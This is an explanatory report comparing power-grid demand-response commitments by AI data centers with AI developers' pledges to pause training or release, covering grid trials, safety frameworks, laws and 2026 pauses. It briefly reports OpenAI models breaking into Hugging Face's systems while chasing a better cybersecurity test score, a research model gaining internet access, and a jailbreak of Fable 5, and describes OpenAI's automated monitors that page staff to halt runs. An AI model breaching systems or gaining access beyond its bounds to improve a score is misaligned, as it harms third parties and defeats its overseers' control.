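The best-documented trials use Emerald AI's software and deliberately exclude batteries and generators. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. Its 256 NVIDIA A100 chips ran a mix of training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference (using a finished model to produce answers).

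The local utilities required the cluster to cut its power use to 25 percent below its average over 15 minutes, hold the reduction for three hours and then return without overshooting. It did so on May 1 and May 3, 2025, in tests timed to match the peaks of two Arizona utilities. In a replay of California's August 2020 grid emergency, the cluster cut its power use by 15 percent and then, on a second order, by another 10 percent. The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs in all, and every experiment met its power target.

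The researchers also report that no job broke its service terms, but those terms were loose. Of the four tiers of jobs, the strictest allowed no slowdown, and the others allowed a job's average speed over three to six hours to fall by up to 10, 25 or 50 percent. Weighted by the number of chips each job used, these allowances would have let the cluster lose between 25 and 37.5 percent of its output, depending on the mixture of jobs. Pausing a quarter of the work would have fitted within that. The trial showed that software can choose which jobs to slow and protect the urgent ones, but not that the cluster could cut its power use without losing output.

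The software also had an easier task than it would on a campus training one very large model. The biggest job in Phoenix used 64 chips, so the software always had several smaller jobs to choose from. A large training run normally keeps all its chips in step, so slowing some holds up the rest. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, also slowed more than fine-tuning or inference did under moderate power limits.

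Williams and colleagues tested the 96-chip cluster in London more extensively. Over five days, National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that utilities fund, sent it 22 events containing more than 200 targets, and it met all of them. Some came without notice, and the software had no advance information about which jobs would start or finish next. In a replay of a 2019 lightning strike that knocked out British power plants, the cluster cut its power use by about 30 percent in 40 seconds. In other tests it cut 40 percent within about a minute, and held reductions of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours. The paper lists the workloads as training, fine-tuning and batch inference, none of which has a user waiting for a response.

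The same team tested moving requests that need an immediate answer between two Oracle sites, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago, each with 80 NVIDIA H100 chips. The researchers lowered the power limit in Ashburn over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. A program that spread requests between the sites detected the slowdown and sent more of them to Chicago. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first word of an answer rose by about 30 milliseconds, too little for a person to notice. The requests came from a test program, not real customers.

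Chicago's power use rose by 3.1 kW as it took over the work. Moving requests from Virginia to Chicago would help if the overload were limited to Virginia's lines, but both places are in PJM. In a shortage across the whole region, like those of June 24, 2025 and July 2, 2026, most of the power saved in one place would be used in the other.

These trials were small. If every chip in Phoenix was drawing 400 watts, about its usual maximum, the 25 percent cut came to 26 kW, and OpenAI's Georgia promise is nearly 40,000 times as large. Most of the people reporting the results work for Emerald AI and others work for NVIDIA, which has invested in it, so they have a stake in the findings. Their measurements seem careful, and the London team checked the chips' own readings against separate meters. But like PJM's old tests, the trials took place when the operator was ready and had agreed to take part.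 They are strong evidence that AI data centers can cut their power use, but they can't show what a company would do if the call came in the last week of a training run it badly wanted to finish.

### What Google and OpenAI have promised

In 2024 the Department of Energy found no American data centers other than Google's that adjusted their operation to grid conditions, according to OK Energy Today's *Google has a plan* (2025). Google began by postponing work such as processing YouTube videos, which it did for grid operators in Belgium and Taiwan. In August 2025 it announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that also cover machine learning. By March 2026 it had added Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, for a total of 1,000 MW (Terrell, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, 2026).

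Google limits the flexibility it offers. Its blog post *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids* says that Search, Maps and cloud customers in fields such as health care need high reliability, and that only certain sites can take part. Google has not disclosed the exact terms. In *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (Wittenberg, 2026), Michael Terrell, the company's head of advanced energy, said only that each arrangement is different.

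OpenAI's plans are for campuses that don't yet exist. Georgia Power is to supply about 3,200 MW to a site in Effingham County, near Savannah, under a 25-year agreement, and OpenAI will provide up to 1,000 MW of demand response. That is 31 percent of the load, a cut no larger than the London cluster achieved. The Current (2026), a Georgia news outlet, reported that the power will arrive in phases from 2028 to 2032, so nobody can test the promise for at least a year.

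In November 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to its future campuses in its Grid Protectors Program. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that the details will vary by campus and that OpenAI will agree with each utility on how much to cut, how fast and for how long. The pledge covers only campuses that OpenAI develops directly, so it excludes the sites that, according to OpenAI's *Stargate Community*, companies such as Microsoft build for it. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that another large company had still been defending the "five nines", or 99.999 percent uptime, a year earlier, but that he thought nobody was doing so any more.

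The number of megawatts is public in both cases, but the yearly limit on hours of interruption and the penalty for not cutting power are not. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that Georgia Power's contract with OpenAI was "fully redacted" (NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*). The Current reported that staff of the state's utility regulator approved the contract in August, after adding protections for other customers' bills. In Oklahoma, three state legislators have asked the state's supreme court to overturn approval of a power deal between the utility OG&E and a Google subsidiary, partly because its terms are secret (Focal News' *Oklahoma Lawmakers Sue Over Secret Google Data Center Power Deal* (2026)).

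Google can also provide flexibility without reducing its own computing. In June 2026 it agreed to fund 100 MW of demand reductions by other electricity customers in PJM through the aggregator Voltus, which would pay homes and businesses to let it manage their batteries and thermostats. Google's head of data center energy said this is often faster and cheaper than shifting the company's own load (Lutz 2026, *Google to fund 100-MW virtual power plant in PJM*). By October the plan had grown to more than 1,000 MW (Howland 2026, *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*).

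This makes economic sense, because a household that lets its thermostat drift for two hours gives up much less than $1,429 per megawatt-hour. It also means that a large part of what Google offers the grid depends on whether Voltus's customers perform and does not require Google to compute less.

### Calls so far

The clearest cases of an AI company cutting load at a utility's request are Google's. In 2024, Google reduced machine-learning load for the Omaha Public Power District during three events. Latitude Media calls them emergencies, while Google calls them "grid events" and the exercise a demonstration. Wittenberg reports that during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, Google cut demand at one of its Oklahoma data centers at the request of the Grand River Dam Authority, a state-owned utility.

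Neither Google's account of Omaha nor Wittenberg's of Oklahoma gives a figure in megawatts. No AI developer seems to have published both the load reduction it committed to and the reduction it delivered for the same call, so outsiders can't calculate performance for any event. Google also chose which events to publicize, and a company is unlikely to publicize a request it turned down. The cases do show that data centers have cut load outside the laboratory, at least once during a dangerous storm.

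Texas provides a little more evidence. ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, said after Winter Storm Fern that some data centers had voluntarily cut their use of grid power (Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026)). ERCOT estimated the cut at about 170 MW but didn't say how many of the data centers run AI, or whether they computed less or switched to generators.

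### Earlier connection, and what happens afterwards

Demand response payments are too small to explain why developers make these offers. Howland reports that all of PJM's demand response earned $523.6 million in 2025. A 1,000 MW campus full of chips renting at $2 an hour each would take in about $12.5 billion a year.

Developers want to open sooner. A utility normally plans for every customer to run at full power on the worst day of the year, so a large new site may wait years for power plants and lines. If the site agrees to cut back on the worst days, the utility can connect it first and build later. Tom Wilson of EPRI told Wittenberg that flexibility can get data centers connected "months to years faster" and that this is the real incentive. She also cites a 2025 Duke University paper by Tyler Norris, who now works at Google. It estimated that the American grid could take on 76,000 MW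 of new load with little new capacity if those customers gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum yearly energy.

A quarter of a percent is equivalent to a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year. The bargain is attractive even with far more interruptions. A campus that opens one year early gains 8,760 hours of running. If it then had to shut down completely for 100 hours every year, it would take nearly 88 years to lose as many hours as it gained. This assumes the chips would otherwise have sat idle, which overstates the gain for a company that could have installed them somewhere else.

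Once the campus is running, though, the developer already has the early connection it wanted. Like the Ohio plant's availability payment, that connection doesn't affect whether cutting power is worthwhile on a particular afternoon. The utility could threaten to disconnect a customer that didn't cut power as promised, but it may have built power plants for that customer and need its payments for 25 years. If the customer left, other customers might have to cover the cost.

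Direct control by the utility would solve the problem of customers not switching off when asked. Georgia Power says it will "have the ability to reduce energy delivered" to OpenAI's site. If it can do this with equipment it operates itself, OpenAI's willingness matters much less. If it has only a contractual right to ask, it may have to rely on its customer to act, as Southern California Edison did in 2000. The public description doesn't make clear which it is.

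Regulators can also require data centers to cut their load. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reports that in July 2026 Texas approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its load rapidly in grid emergencies. The state also limited the data center's participation in demand response programs, presumably so that its owner isn't paid for cuts it already has to make. Geman reports that a bill in the US Senate would explicitly let states make such cuts a condition of grid service. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, found that utilities and developers were still looking for a common standard.

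Even without a switch or a large penalty, a developer has reasons to comply. A four-hour call for 1,000 MW would cost it about $5.7 million at a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and some of the delayed work could run later. That is small compared with the price of a campus, which The Current puts at $20 billion, or with the value of the approvals the company will need for its next one. But the need for future approvals encourages compliance only if regulators in other states would hear about a broken promise, and secret terms make that less likely. This incentive would also be weaker for a company with no more campuses to build.

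### Mines that now host AI

Some bitcoin miners are turning over their buildings and grid connections to AI. In June 2024, Core Scientific, a large mining company, announced that it would host about 200 MW of computing equipment for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The 12-year contracts were expected to bring in about $3.5 billion, or roughly $166 per megawatt-hour of capacity, with CoreWeave supplying the chips. A miner whose machines use 30 joules per terahash takes in $69 per megawatt-hour and has to buy the machines itself.

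Converting a mine to AI hosting changes who loses money when the site stops. A mine's owner loses a little bitcoin and can decide alone. A host with an AI tenant would interrupt the tenant's work, worth perhaps $1,429 per megawatt-hour (MWh) if chips rent at $2 an hour, and might break a promise of continuous power. Mines in Texas generally stop when power costs more than about $70 to $90 per MWh. Even if it paid the market price, an AI site would have no reason to stop on price alone until power cost about 16 to 20 times as much.

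The Texas transmission charge shows the difference between miners and AI sites. Stopping for 96 hours each summer to avoid the four peaks costs a miner about a tenth of what it saves. The same 96 hours would cost an AI site about $137,000 per megawatt, twice what it could save. Running diesel generators for those hours would cost about $27,000 per megawatt in fuel, so the site would save money that way if its permits allowed it, but permits for emergency generators often don't.

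ERCOT's forecasts now assume that cryptocurrency mines will be off when power is scarce. For every 1,000 MW of mines converted to AI data centers, ERCOT should expect to lose most of the 1,000 MW reduction in demand that miners used to make without being asked, unless the new tenants have agreed to replace it.

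## Commitments by AI developers to stop

When a utility calls on an AI campus to cut its power use, the work can usually resume the same evening. Keeping a commitment to stop can be a much greater sacrifice, because a developer may have to leave a model untrained or unreleased until it has solved a safety problem, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. Developers began making such commitments in 2023, and lawmakers have since added a few legal duties. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work.

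A commitment to stop has to settle five things:

1. The trigger, which is the condition that brings the commitment into force.
2. Who decides that the condition holds.
3. What must halt: training, release, use inside the company or use by customers.
4. How soon it must halt.
5. What follows if the developer carries on.

PJM's contracts with large power users settle all five questions, though since 2024 the answer to the last has usually been "nothing." AI developers' commitments are much vaguer, especially about the trigger and the consequences.

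### Anthropic's pause clause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, which became stricter for more dangerous models. According to the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaces Anthropic's ability to follow its own safety procedures.

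Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes a log of the changes.

| Version | Date | What happened to the promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept, with longer gaps between tests and a looser trigger for autonomous models |
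| 2.1 | March 2025 | Kept, but without the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Kept, with a narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed; Anthropic would delay only in certain competitive situations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Not restored, but Anthropic noted that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | No change; outside trustees may demand an external review |
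| 3.3 | May 2026 | No change; new wording for the biological weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | No change; new definition of the threshold for automated research |

Anthropic had eased the conditions around the clause well before removing it. Under the first version, a model able to copy itself and keep running without human help would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing, because it had decided that the level of ability it first had in mind did not require those safeguards. In May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting around its filters.

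These reasons may well be sound, but Anthropic judged them itself, and each change also made it easier for the company to carry on.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of other rounds, and in one area did not design its tests to show the safety margin it had promised. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It also lengthened the permitted gap between rounds from three months to six, so the late round would now be within the limit.

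Anthropic made the large change to its policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the old policy had matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. By its own account, Anthropic gave up the clause before this had happened.

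Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that it was easy to think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers regard the change as a broken commitment.

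Both accounts can be true, since the text allowed revision and some staff evidently described it as binding. An outsider trying to predict what a developer will do should give more weight to the text. A company that can amend its own promise will keep the promise only while it expects to lose more by amending it than by keeping it, and the expected damage to Anthropic's reputation was not enough to prevent the amendment.

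### When Anthropic would still delay

The current policy commits Anthropic to delaying development and release in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, one or more competitors have such a model, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument. It then delays until its own protections are as good as theirs.

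That leaves out the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and the commitment doesn't take effect without clear or strong evidence.

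The definition of "highly capable" is demanding. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, a ninefold gain. At double speed, two such years would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain.

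The July revision clarified how this test treats AI tools that keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without the tools, and they keep it at ninefold. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even though the tools make an enormous difference, because the trend is steady and might well stay that way. This is a defensible way to detect runaway progress, but it also means that AI could do most of the research at Anthropic for some time without triggering any commitment to delay.

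Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks rivals already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must also approve. Outside review is required only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trustees request it. Staff can report violations anonymously. A third party reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

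### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Its first version, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical," OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. A group of senior staff advises company leaders, who make the decisions, and the board can overrule them.

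The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's commitment is firmer than Anthropic's because it applies until OpenAI publicly relaxes it, whereas Anthropic's begins only once Anthropic has enough evidence about its competitors.

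The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a governance body inside the company to approve a written case that a model is safe before its general release, if the model has reached a "critical capability level." For some risks, the same requirement applies to large-scale use within Google. The framework states that Google's adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers do something similar.

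All three companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 original signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed that date. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft in time and promised a revised version within three months, but published it about three months late.

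| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Seoul (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or safe rivals | "High" or "Critical" capability | A critical capability level | Risk above the company's own threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and policy officer | Company leaders | An internal governance body | The company |
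| What halts | Development and release, as needed | Release at High; development too at Critical | General release and some internal use | Development or release |
| How soon | No deadline | Before release; no deadline for development | Before release | No deadline |
| If it carries on | Internal reports; notice to the board | The board can intervene | No stated penalty | No penalty |

In all four texts, the company decides whether the trigger applies to itself. Three also make at least part of the commitment depend on what rivals do. The exception, the Seoul text, is the oldest and has the fewest procedures to support it.

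### What the law can stop

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three main laws that lets an authority demand a halt.

| Law | Main duty | Can an authority order a halt? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable models | The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher |
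| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began in August 2026. It can remove a model from the European market, which would stop sales there more readily than training in Texas. It does not appear to have used this power yet.

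Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its accompanying code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories to the code's safety chapter promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict or recall it until they do. This comes closest to a stop commitment with legal weight. The weakness is again in the condition for stopping, since each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Commission can examine them.

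California and New York considered stronger rules but did not adopt them. California's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The final version, negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul, removed the ban and reduced the fines.

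California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but the companies keep separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary promises. Anthropic deals with SB 53 outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with legal duties such as the EU's in mind, and keeps its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. A regulator would therefore find it easier to enforce the legal documents than the more ambitious ones, which contain most of the promises to stop.

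The American fines are small compared with the revenue lost by stopping. A 1,000 MW campus of AI chips renting at $2 an hour each takes in about $1.4 million an hour, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 42 minutes of revenue. The European fine is substantial, since a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, or about 44 days of revenue from the same campus.

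### The halt that the US government ordered

The American government has nevertheless halted the use of two AI models, under a law unrelated to AI safety. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company therefore had to disable both models for every customer and was doing so. Its other models stayed available.

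The government had apparently learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but thinks this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

The government never published its export control order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the order most likely rested on a 2018 export control law, under which the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. Officials had regularly used such letters for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that applying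 the law to the mere use of a model was also new. Willful violations can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages, and Anthropic restored Fable on about July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier resisted requests to take the model off the market voluntarily. Anthropic therefore declined a request but obeyed an order within hours, although both concerned the same model and much the same complaint.

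The case is good evidence that a government can stop the public use of a model that a company wants to keep selling, at least when the company fears prosecution. It is weaker evidence about training, because the order withdrew a product and did not mention halting development of the next one. The order was also not a dependable safety mechanism, because nobody outside the government knew what had triggered it or what would end it. Anthropic later agreed to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release, partly to avoid a repeat.

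In March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer and fall of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on tasks for long periods and gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to design new tests.

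In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped its strongest models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

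In August, OpenAI went further, announcing that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead, and customers could still use its released models.

A written commitment may have required at least part of OpenAI's slowdown. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework requires halting development of a model at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra's possible "Critical" capabilities as one of two reasons for slowing down, but it wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold and did not say that the framework obliged it to stop. It then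 set stricter security rules, let some Astra work resume under them, and kept a significant number of other jobs paused. By September 11 it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI suspected that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, stopped some of the work, built new safeguards and continued. On a generous reading, this is how the framework was meant to work. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have halted development, not just certain parts of it. The framework's text doesn't settle which reading is right, because OpenAI decides both whether a model is at the Critical level and which safeguards are enough.

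OpenAI's new monitoring rule is much clearer because it specifies the trigger, the people responsible, what has to stop and the deadline, and makes stopping the default. Automated detectors watch the strongest models during training runs and evaluations that use tools. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers one activity at a time and has no stated penalty. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activities it monitors.

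The second big pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in response to a research model gaining limited internet access. The monitoring rule may have required staff to stop the run involved, but the published rules did not clearly require an 11-day pause across all the strongest models. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

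OpenAI went beyond its written duties, which is the best evidence so far that a leading developer will interrupt valuable work after a scare. But the pauses were short, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a government order, so OpenAI had practical reasons to fix the problem before letting its models run again. A developer may also lose less from a pause than it seems if the chips can do other work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

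### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic told reporters in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On November 30 it announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models do what people intend). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

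Amodei said that no incident lay behind the decision. Anthropic also did not claim that either of the two situations in its policy had arisen, so no written commitment required the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents these steps as a voluntary start on rules that he wants Congress to impose on everyone, and hopes to "formalize" them over time. In the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also a commitment to stop in a loose sense, but its trigger is Anthropic's own opinion.

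Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models continued. The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks, because the researchers can prepare the run in the meantime and other developers have not stopped.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on news of the delay. The rise may have had other causes, but it does not suggest that investors saw the delay as a great sacrifice.

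| Stop | Did a written commitment require it? | Who declared it | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Perhaps in part | OpenAI | Smaller training runs, released products |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Perhaps for the run that reached the internet | OpenAI | Less capable models, released products |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | No | Anthropic | Smaller-scale research, released products |
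| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No, but a government order did | The US government | Anthropic's other models |

Outsiders could easily confirm the June halt because customers lost access, but they had no comparable way to check the others. A grid operator can confirm that a factory has cut its power use by reading its meter, but a data center that has paused one training run may use just as much power for something else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

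Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, who could in principle see whether a large run has started. OpenAI said in August that it would involve external organizations as its approach develops. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

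### The antitrust suit

Developers often say they can't stop alone because rivals would overtake them. Stopping together would address this, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. On September 18, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions worth less.

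The plaintiffs object to an agreement between rivals. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, as AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. As evidence that the developers coordinated, they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The developers see that pressure as the reason they need to coordinate.

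A weakness of the suit is that four executives saying in public that they like an idea is not obviously an agreement, and companies may lawfully act alike if each decides for itself. But arguing that the slowdown served safety may not help the companies much. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low prices led to dangerous buildings.

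Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their damages. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month in value over a six-month slowdown, the damages would be $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. A developer that broke its published safety framework in California would face at most $1 million per violation. On these invented numbers, a developer would take a far greater legal risk by agreeing with rivals to stop than by breaking a promise to stop.

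Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them by granting a narrow waiver. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. But a waiver from the executive branch would be of limited use, because a Justice Department promise not to sue wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like these four. Only Congress can exempt an agreement from the antitrust laws altogether.

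Later in September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A law requiring every developer to stop under the same conditions would remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies would not need to agree among themselves.

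## Does the evidence from power grids carry over to AI developers?

No law yet makes every AI developer stop under the same conditions, so any forecast of what developers will do at a dangerous moment has to rest on their own promises, the few pauses of 2026 and the experience of other industries. The argument for learning from power grids has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users who have promised to switch off do so when it costs them less than carrying on.
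2. A stop commitment puts an AI developer in the same position.
3. Stopping costs a developer more than it costs most power users, and breaking the promise costs it less.
4. Outsiders can meter a cut in electricity use, but they have no good way to measure a cut in AI development.
5. So unless the terms change, developers will tend to stop late, stop only part of the work, or redefine their commitments so that no stop is due.

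Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the version above is a reconstruction. The nearest published comparison is *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study that compares AI systems with escalators, process plants and railways. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, examines five places where the authority to pause a developer might lie, including the company's own policy, its customers and the partners that finance its computing, and finds none of them ready to use it.

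### Do users switch off when it pays?

The best support for this comes from Texas, where bitcoin mines made their largest cut in power use, during Winter Storm Fern, without an emergency call. PJM's results also fit, since independent aggregators' customers delivered only 61 percent of their commitments in the summer of 2025, when ignoring a call carried no penalty.

But utilities' own programs more than met their commitments that summer under the same PJM rules. In California in 2000, PG&E's customers did far better than Edison's under similar discounts and penalties. The results evidently depended a great deal on who had signed up, whether they could stop safely, and perhaps who operated the switch.

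People can also fail to stop something when they have nothing to lose by stopping it. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button was nobody's job. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a worrying test result that dozens of staff see but none has a duty to act on.

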